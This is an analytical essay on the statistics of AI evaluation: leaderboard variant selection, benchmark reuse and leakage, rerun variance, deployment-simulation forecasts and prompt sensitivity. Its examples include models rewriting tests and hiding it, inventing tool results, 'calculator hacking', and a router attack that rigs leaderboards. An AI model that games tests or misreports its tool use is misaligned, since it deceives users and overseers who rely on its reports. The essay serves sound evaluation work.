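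The two sides disagree more seriously about how large the effect becomes with many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants are equally good. The best of 50 should then score 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. With the wider intervals in Cohere's experiment, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

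A technical note from the operator's side, *Feedback on Figure 7*, identifies the main reason for the disagreement. The best of several variants may score highest because it is better or because it was lucky, and the simulation counted both as distortion. Finding the better variant is what a benchmark is for. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of σ, then the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

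τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 10 points and σ is 5, 80% of the lead is real, but if τ is 5 and σ is 11, 17% is. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's variants, so they could not calculate this share for them.

LMArena also has a remedy that no drug company has, because the published model keeps collecting votes. If a variant wins through luck in its first 3,000 votes and then receives 27,000 more, the 11 points it gained by luck shrink to about 1. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately, but a tested model's score remains preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. This deals well with luck, but the launch-day headlines appear before those votes come in.

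Collecting more votes cannot correct a score that belongs to a different model. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta appears to have chosen the best-scoring model for each test, so that no single model had all the published scores.

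### What one success can prove

Repeated attempts don't weaken the evidence that a model can do something, as long as others can verify a success. If a model finds a correct proof of an unproved theorem after 9,999 failures, the proof is still correct. Likewise, one verified transcript in which a model rewrites a test and hides having done so shows that the model sometimes does this. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour should therefore try as many prompts as the budget allows.

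However, the check has to be much more reliable than the model. If a grading program wrongly accepts one bad solution in 1,000, 10,000 bad attempts will produce about ten apparent successes. The task must also be hard to get right by luck. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

Showing that a model can do something also doesn't show how often it does it. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a computer system once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can test each attempt automatically may be able to make the few thousand needed for a likely success. A programmer who relies on the model's first answer would call the same model useless. Both need to know the rate, and once an evaluator reports a rate, the search that produced it matters again.

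Searching harder on one side can easily distort a comparison. If a developer tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on an equally good competitor, then reports the best score for its own, its model will appear 3.7 points ahead on average, assuming each score has a standard error of 2 points. The developer may believe it is being thorough, since it knows its own model better and has more ideas for prompting it.

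Claims of absence carry the most weight in a decision to release a model. Suppose the model does have a dangerous fault, and the developer has 20 independent tests that each detect it 90% of the time. The chance that at least one test finds nothing is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a faulty model and about 18 show the fault. If the developer publishes only a test that missed it, readers will see no sign of the fault. A broad search that finds no fault is the best evidence that none exists, provided the developer reports every test. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. Thousands of clean runs under one prompt and harness are no evidence about how the model behaves under an untested prompt.

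### Reused test sets

Selection has done less harm to the public test sets used to compare AI models than these calculations suggest. For years, thousands of researchers adjusted image-recognition programs to score well on the same few collections of pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, as Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert recount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The drop came largely from differences between the old and new images, and little of it came from overfitting, meaning adjustment to the peculiarities of one test set.

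Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a site where thousands of teams may compete on one problem. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part hidden. The public rankings predicted the rankings on the hidden part well. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which recommends such contests for testing language models, calls this a deep surprise.

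Part of the explanation is how slowly luck accumulates on a large test. If k models are all fixed before anyone sees a score on the test, and the test has n questions, then with 95% probability every measured accuracy lies within

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

of the true one. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 models this is 2.3 percentage points. For a million models it is 3.0.

The formula fails once developers use earlier scores to design later models. In the worst case, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of k instead of its logarithm. From 1,000 models to a million, the logarithm doubles, while the square root grows about 32-fold. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested that the worst case seemed not to happen because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best, and so learn little about the test from most submissions. Models trained for the same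 benchmark also tend to make similar mistakes, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky high score.

Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the gain from choosing models by their scores on the test data, a practice textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets. In each round they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, such as how fast it learned. They then picked the best version by its score on the test data and, separately, by its score on other data set aside for the purpose. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test data gained nothing in 48% of rounds, almost always because both methods chose the same version. On a language task about recognising paraphrases, it gained nothing in only 13% of rounds. The average gain was real but usually smaller than the ordinary variation between rounds, and the ranking of networks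 barely changed when every network was treated the same way. The language models in the study had at most 142 million weights, far fewer than the models companies now sell.

Work on larger language models is less reassuring. Leaderboards now often report scores on many tasks, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this undermines Blum and Hardt's explanation. New records are rare in a single ranking, but when there are several tasks and many ways to weight them, many more models can be the best at something, and each one's score reveals more about the test. It takes only a modest number of tasks, proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions, to bring back the square root.

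They also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. The attack submits thousands of random routers, each of which sends some questions to one model and the rest to another. It then uses the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final router was a false winner in 49% of trials on average, meaning that it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had dominated, the final router was a false winner in 95% of trials. The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. No ordinary team submits that many models to a leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development produces false winners. But automated developers could approach that many submissions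 on an internal test, where each attempt may cost very little.

Models can also learn the answers outright. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models (those not yet instruction-tuned) can reproduce whole test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for these questions lowers some models' scores substantially and changes the ranking. Reporting every run would not reveal this leakage, because it does not come from selecting among runs. If a developer trains on test data deliberately, the amount needed to reach first place depends on how the leaderboard combines its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, on a benchmark of 24 tasks, a typical model would need training on 13 to come first by average score, but on 22 if the ranking uses the share of other models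 beaten on each task.

The reassuring results from image benchmarks don't refute Vaccaro's argument, because those tests had fixed questions and fixed scoring, and she already placed such tests among the safer cases. An evaluator who writes new scenarios to see whether a model cheats can adjust far more. The image results are also reassuring mostly about how models rank. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two models that both score 12% lower on new images, but a developer deciding whether a 3% rate of cheating is low enough for release needs the rate itself to be right.

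## The case that more runs cannot fix an indirect measure

Even an evaluator who reports every run can get that rate wrong, for three reasons. The model may have cheated more or less often than usual by luck. The 200 tasks may have prompted more cheating than other tasks the evaluator could have written. And how the model handles a planted error in an artificial task may poorly predict how it treats people who rely on its work. Reruns reduce only the error due to luck. The sceptical argument is that after a few runs of each item, this is the smallest of the three errors, so further reruns add very little.

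### Luck and the choice of items

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. If there are n items and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of its average score is

(B + W/K) / n

Wang separated the variance into B, the variance between items, and W, the average variance between runs of the same item. Averaging K independent runs divides W by K but does not change B, because all K runs use the same item. Averaging over n items divides both parts by n.

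Take a test of 200 items on which the model's chance of success, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Then

B = ∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12

W = ∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6

With one run per item, the variance is 0.25/200 and the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is 6.9 points either way. With ten runs per item the margin is 4.4 points, and with infinitely many it would still be 4.0.

The first few reruns are worth doing. With one run per item, luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance in this example, and the choice of items accounts for the rest. A second run of each item removes a third of the total variance, and four runs in total remove half. No number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. Miller advises evaluators to choose K so that W/K is much smaller than B, and then to stop.

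New items reduce both parts of the variance. If the evaluator runs 2,000 different items once each instead of 200 items ten times, the margin falls from 4.4 points to 2.2. But AI testing is cheap mostly when it repeats existing items, because a run may cost a dollar, while a good new item can take a person hours to write and check.

Real tests can gain even less from repetition than this example suggests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites a calculation by Žatuchin. Going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 for an error-free measurement, from 0.347 to 0.365.

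The formula also shows how uncertain the 3% in the cheating example is. If all 60 dishonest runs came from six tasks, the margin is 2.4 points, so the rate on tasks of this kind could be from 0.6% to 5.4%. If they came from 60 different tasks, the margin is 0.6 points. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 runs as independent would report 0.7 points in both cases, and in the first case would claim three times the precision the test had.

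### Why temperature zero does not help

Setting a model's temperature to zero should make it always give the same answer, which removes W and the need for more than one run per item. Miller shows that this can simply move the variance from W to B, which reruns can't reduce.

His example is a true-or-false test that the model answers with one word. At a temperature of 1, its chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At zero it always picks the likelier word, so it gets an item right every time if that chance was above one-half and wrong every time otherwise. Half the items now score 1 and half score 0, which raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. With 200 items the margin is 6.9 points, the same as for a single run at a temperature of 1. Ten runs at a temperature of 1 would reduce the margin to 4.4 points, but ten runs at zero would only repeat the same answers.

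Setting the temperature to zero can change the average too. If the chance of success ranges evenly from one-third to 1 across the items, the model's accuracy is 67% at a temperature of 1. At zero it is 75%, because the chance of success is above one-half on three-quarters of the items. The distortion can be much worse for rare behaviour. If a model has a 3% chance of cheating on each task at the temperature customers use, and the decision comes down to one choice of word, it will never cheat at zero, and an evaluator testing there would report a rate of 0%.

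Testing at temperature zero is right if people will use the model at temperature zero. For questions with a one-word answer, an evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word has a better way to remove W. The probability of the right answer equals the average score over infinitely many runs, and using it leaves B unchanged. This method doesn't work when the model has to reason at length or carry out a series of actions, which rules out most tests of whether it cheats.

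### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

Whether B belongs in the margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that developers usually report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as report AI 800-3.

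The best estimate of both may be the same average score, but the margins differ. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so B drops out and the variance is W/(Kn). These are the margins for the example with 200 items:

| Runs per item | Total runs | Margin for these 200 items | Margin for all items like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 400 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
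| 10 | 2,000 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |

A developer can make the margin in the third column as small as it likes by paying for more runs. But it is a mistake to use that margin to support a claim about the fourth column, such as that a model is better at science because it did better on one set of science questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the paper, some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gives a margin of error that is valid for generalized accuracy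 but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

The paper recommends a type of regression, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates the variation between questions (B) from the variation between runs of the same question (W). A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their success varied a lot between questions. On the arguments, the reverse was true. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore add new questions for the table task, but would gain more from reruns on the argument task.

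The difficulty labels that question writers gave GPQA-Diamond's questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an evaluator who tries to write a balanced set of easy and hard scenarios may not succeed.

Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions of the same kind as those in the test. The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of that kind, but in practice people write them or collect them from wherever they can. Questions of that kind may also differ from what users ask for.

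### Failures that do not appear

When a test finds no failures, the formula for the variance gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate p could be without making a clean result surprising. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

as an upper bound with 95% confidence. If the model had not cheated in any of the 2,000 runs, the bound would be 0.15%. That assumes the runs are independent. If cheating depends mainly on the task, the ten runs of each task count as little more than one, and the bound is closer to 3/200, or 1.5%.

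Even a low bound can allow many failures on a heavily used service. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models respond to 100,000 conversations, so a failure that never appeared would have a bound of 0.003%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 300 failures a day. The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested.

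### The gap between a score and real use

The third error is the difference between the model's average result on all items of a given kind and the rate that matters in use. If this gap is D, the expected squared error of the score is

D² + (B + W/K) / n

Suppose D is 10 points in the example with 200 items. With one run per item, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 10.6 points. Ten runs per item reduce it to 10.2, and infinitely many runs of infinitely many items would reduce it to 10.0. An evaluator can estimate B and W from the test results, but not D.

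In the cheating example, D could easily be larger than the score. Every task had a planted error, so the 3% is the rate at which the model cheats when it cannot succeed honestly. If one real programming task in 50 has that problem and the model behaves the same way, it will cheat on 0.06% of real tasks. If real users push the model harder than the evaluator did, or check its work less, the rate could be higher. The evaluator can't learn how often real tests contain errors by running the artificial tasks again.

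Research on the values language models express gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Didenko and colleagues describe an earlier study, STONIC, which compared models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. The rank correlation for the median model was 0.04, which is practically none. They also cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between the values they elicited from models and the models' behaviour in a donation task. Both studies compare one test with another, so they don't measure the gap between a test and real use. But a researcher could give a model the questionnaire a thousand times, get a very precise profile of its values, and still not know what it would do.

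### Randomised trials of help from AI

For some risks, the outcome that matters is what people can do with a model's help. Developers and governments worry that AI models could help people with little training acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Leading models already outperform experts on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores mean that models help novices succeed in a laboratory.

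The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, and assessors judged their results without knowing which group each person was in. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

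The trial found no sign of the large benefit that the written tests might have led people to expect, but it can't rule out a modest one. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. By a textbook formula, a trial would need about 425 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

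Participants' opinions were also a poor guide. As the trial went on, people without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with access became less convinced that the models had helped.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. Many of them address problems that don't arise when testing a model alone. People in the control group may secretly use AI, a developer may update the model partway through, and participants may learn from one another, which makes the comparison less clear. In the biology trial, four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The paper recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model,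 task and people, not about AI in general.

In such trials evaluators, much like drug companies, pay for each participant's time, get one result from each, and wait. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, when the developers had already released newer models. The trial still used a surrogate, because its tasks stood in for something nobody would let participants attempt, but it removed the need to assume that a person can use what a model knows, which was a large part of the gap. A trial every few months is hardly practical for a developer comparing new models, so developers will still rely mostly on test scores. The trial is a reason to treat those scores as evidence of what a model knows, and to be cautious about inferring how much the model will help someone.

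### Forecasts checked after release

Evaluators can reply that a surrogate can be checked. A company that runs a model for the public can compare the model's behavior after release with the test predictions. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a method for this called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed it further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and checked its forecasts on several releases.

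They take real conversations between users and the previous model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An LLM judge checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same judge with the same instructions checks a sample of the new model's real replies. The test conversations are a random sample of real use, which removes much of the gap between testing and real use that artificial scenarios create, and they contain little that would let the model recognise a test.

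OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It compared the simulation method with Challenging Prompts, a set of past conversations in which models had misbehaved. For nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7.

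The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some striking successes and some bad misses. These are some of each, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
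| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

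Across the 20 behaviours tested for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of them, and its average accuracy was no higher. OpenAI puts more weight on the behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate on 8 of those 11. Developers most need to catch these changes, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change that much. Choosing them afterwards biases the comparison in the simulation's favour, because a forecast of no change is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

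Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, one day before they looked at the real rates. Later they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. They report all three versions and warn that the final advantage over Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmed, although its p-value is just under 5%.

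Rerunning the model did help the researchers find out why forecasts failed. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own release. If the simulation had been faithful, the rates in the new replies would have matched the real ones, apart from sampling error. The largest errors remained, so changes in what users were asking could not be the main cause. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves the public, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, and the estimate will be tested on the next few releases.

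### Limits of the forecasts

About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4, so its rates are very precise. But judging whether forecasts will hold up for the next model depends on the number of releases, and the 27 comparisons come from only three, all by one company. Forecasts for different misbehaviours in the same release aren't independent, since a fault in the simulation software can throw off several at once. More conversations from the same three releases would not help, so evaluators have to wait for new ones. At OpenAI's recent pace that takes months, which is still much faster than a confirmatory drug trial.

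The real rates also come from an LLM judge. If the judge always misses a certain kind of deception, it will miss it both in the simulation and after release, and the forecast will still look excellent. For several behaviours, the judge also relies on the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, so it may miss a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal what it is doing. Counting flagged replies also doesn't measure harm, because a false claim about a tool may waste a week of one user's work and have no effect on another user.

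The main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in which a model can change files and run commands. Replaying that work is difficult because the files and websites have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones and was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

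Outside evaluators don't have the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For behaviours that arise mostly when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report WildChat errors about 37 times as large as for the rest, presumably because WildChat contains little work of that kind.

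They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies and compared the ranking with scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates high-stakes scenarios. The two methods put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that a model's behaviour in everyday conversations predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could also mean that Petri's scores depend largely on everyday faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. Agreement between two surrogates can't show which explanation is right, because neither ranking has been compared with serious harm in use.

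Serious harm may also be too rare for the method to detect. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If the failure depends on something only the new model can do, the old conversations may never provoke it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests designed to provoke failures, even though those tests don't measure how often the failures will happen.

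OpenAI used both kinds of evidence when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. It also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a type of failure never appeared in those tasks, the 3/n rule would put its rate below about 0.006% for work of that kind. That limit may not apply to customers, because some of them may be trying to get the model to attack someone and OpenAI's own staff are not.

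## How far results depend on the prompt, the test software and the scoring rule

An evaluator's choice of prompt, harness and scoring rule matters only if it changes the result. If every reasonable specification of the cheating test gave a rate close to 3%, forking paths would do little harm. Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications gave very different results, but her simulation mixed arbitrary choices with real differences between models. Other researchers have held the model and the questions fixed and changed only the choices that should not affect the result.

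### Format and punctuation

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompt. One format might introduce a text with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE" and a dash. They measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, across 320 formats, the median spread per task was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

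The prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under another format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported a significant lead for either model.

Later models showed the same weakness. Many tests give the model a few solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between these examples. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for a small Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen and 29.4 for a Gemma. They could rank any of the three first by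 choosing the separator. A Llama model nearly nine times as large was no less sensitive to the separator. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

These spreads are larger than the typical effect. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the separators with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The spread also grows with the number of formats tried, which makes it hard to compare spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 3.1 standard deviations for 10 formats, 4.1 for 30 and 5.8 for 320.

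### Rigid marking

GPT-4o could presumably still answer correctly when question marks separated the examples, but it may have replied in a form that the marking program did not accept. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from marking that rejects correct answers because of their form.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and marked the results in two ways. In the traditional way, the model doesn't write an answer to a multiple-choice question. Instead, a program checks how probable the model considers each option as the next piece of text and counts the most likely one as its answer. A model trained to begin with "The answer is" may give every option a low probability, and a small change to the template can then change which option ranks highest. Sclar and colleagues' main results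 used this method. For open questions, the traditional program extracts an answer by fixed rules and may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The second way used an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read the model's full reply and compare its meaning with the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under traditional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. Under the judge the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The text gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It is probably 1.7.) The order of the models became steadier too. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order:

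| Benchmark | Traditional marking | LLM judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The exception was MATH, where the marking program uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions and did as well as the judge. So the remedy is accurate marking, whether or not a language model does it. On GPQA, however, the order of four similar models still depended heavily on the template, even with a judge.

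### Steady averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. They take this as evidence of robustness, but on more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out in the average score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern.

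In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording problems changes results, using an LLM judge. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, had a language model reword each problem in about 20 ways, and had another discard any version whose answer had changed. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as originally written. It solved 38.2% under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. Averaged over eight models and all three benchmarks, the gap between the share solved under every wording and the share solved under at least one was 74.7 percentage points.

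That number sounds worse than it is. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each version of a problem, independently, its chance of solving the original and all 20 rewordings is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

Phi-4's 38.2% is therefore compatible with almost no change in average accuracy. Thakur and colleagues also report that the strongest models lose more from rewording than they gain, but much of this is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points and can lose up to 93.4. When they replaced the language models that wrote, checked and judged the rewordings, the share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, but the ranking of models by fragility barely changed.

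For newer models, the most useful numbers come from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the answers. The table shows how many points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
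|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The first column is weak evidence about forking paths, because no careful evaluator would fill a prompt with typos. It is more relevant to real use, since users do make typos. For an evaluator choosing between clean wordings, the paraphrase column is the relevant one, and most of its entries are below 1 point. GPT-5's 5.7 points is an exception, and it might be smaller with more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its rewording may also have made the questions more uniform and easier to read.

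Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the order of the models in 63% of cases, though two close models swapping places is enough to count. Still, developers often advertise leads of a point or two, and even these modest effects matter for leads that small.

### Questions without a right answer

When a question has a correct answer, a capable model tends to give that answer however the question is worded. Tests of a model's values or habits have no correct answers to keep its responses consistent. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of survey items on politics and values, using models from four families. For each item, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer.

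| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

The last row, which Kamal and colleagues present as their main finding, is hard to believe. A model's consistency on an item can't be lower than its accuracy, because the correct answer is one of the answers it can give. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right when the options were reordered. But small models from the same four families scored 83% to 90% on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' tests. Perhaps the calculation counted a change of letter as a change of answer, even when the model chose the same option after it moved from A to C.

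The other rows don't have this problem, and belief-style answers are less stable in all of them, slightly for synonyms and much more for layout. With option order left out and two further kinds of change included (spelling mistakes and logically equivalent instructions), the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for belief-style ones. An evaluator should therefore expect presentation to affect a model's answer about whether it would ever deceive a user more than its answer to a chemistry question. Kamal and colleagues tested only forced choices, so their figures may not apply to what a model does in a long task.

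### Errors from the judge

Replacing a rigid program with an LLM judge removes one source of error and introduces another. If the model cheats in a share p of runs, and the judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, the measured rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 3% of runs are dishonest (p), and the scorer flags 90% of those (s) and 1% of honest runs (f). The evaluator then measures a rate of 3.7%. If f is 5%, the measured rate is 7.6%, and most of the flagged runs are false alarms. These errors distort the measured rate more when the behaviour is rare, because there are more honest runs to misjudge.

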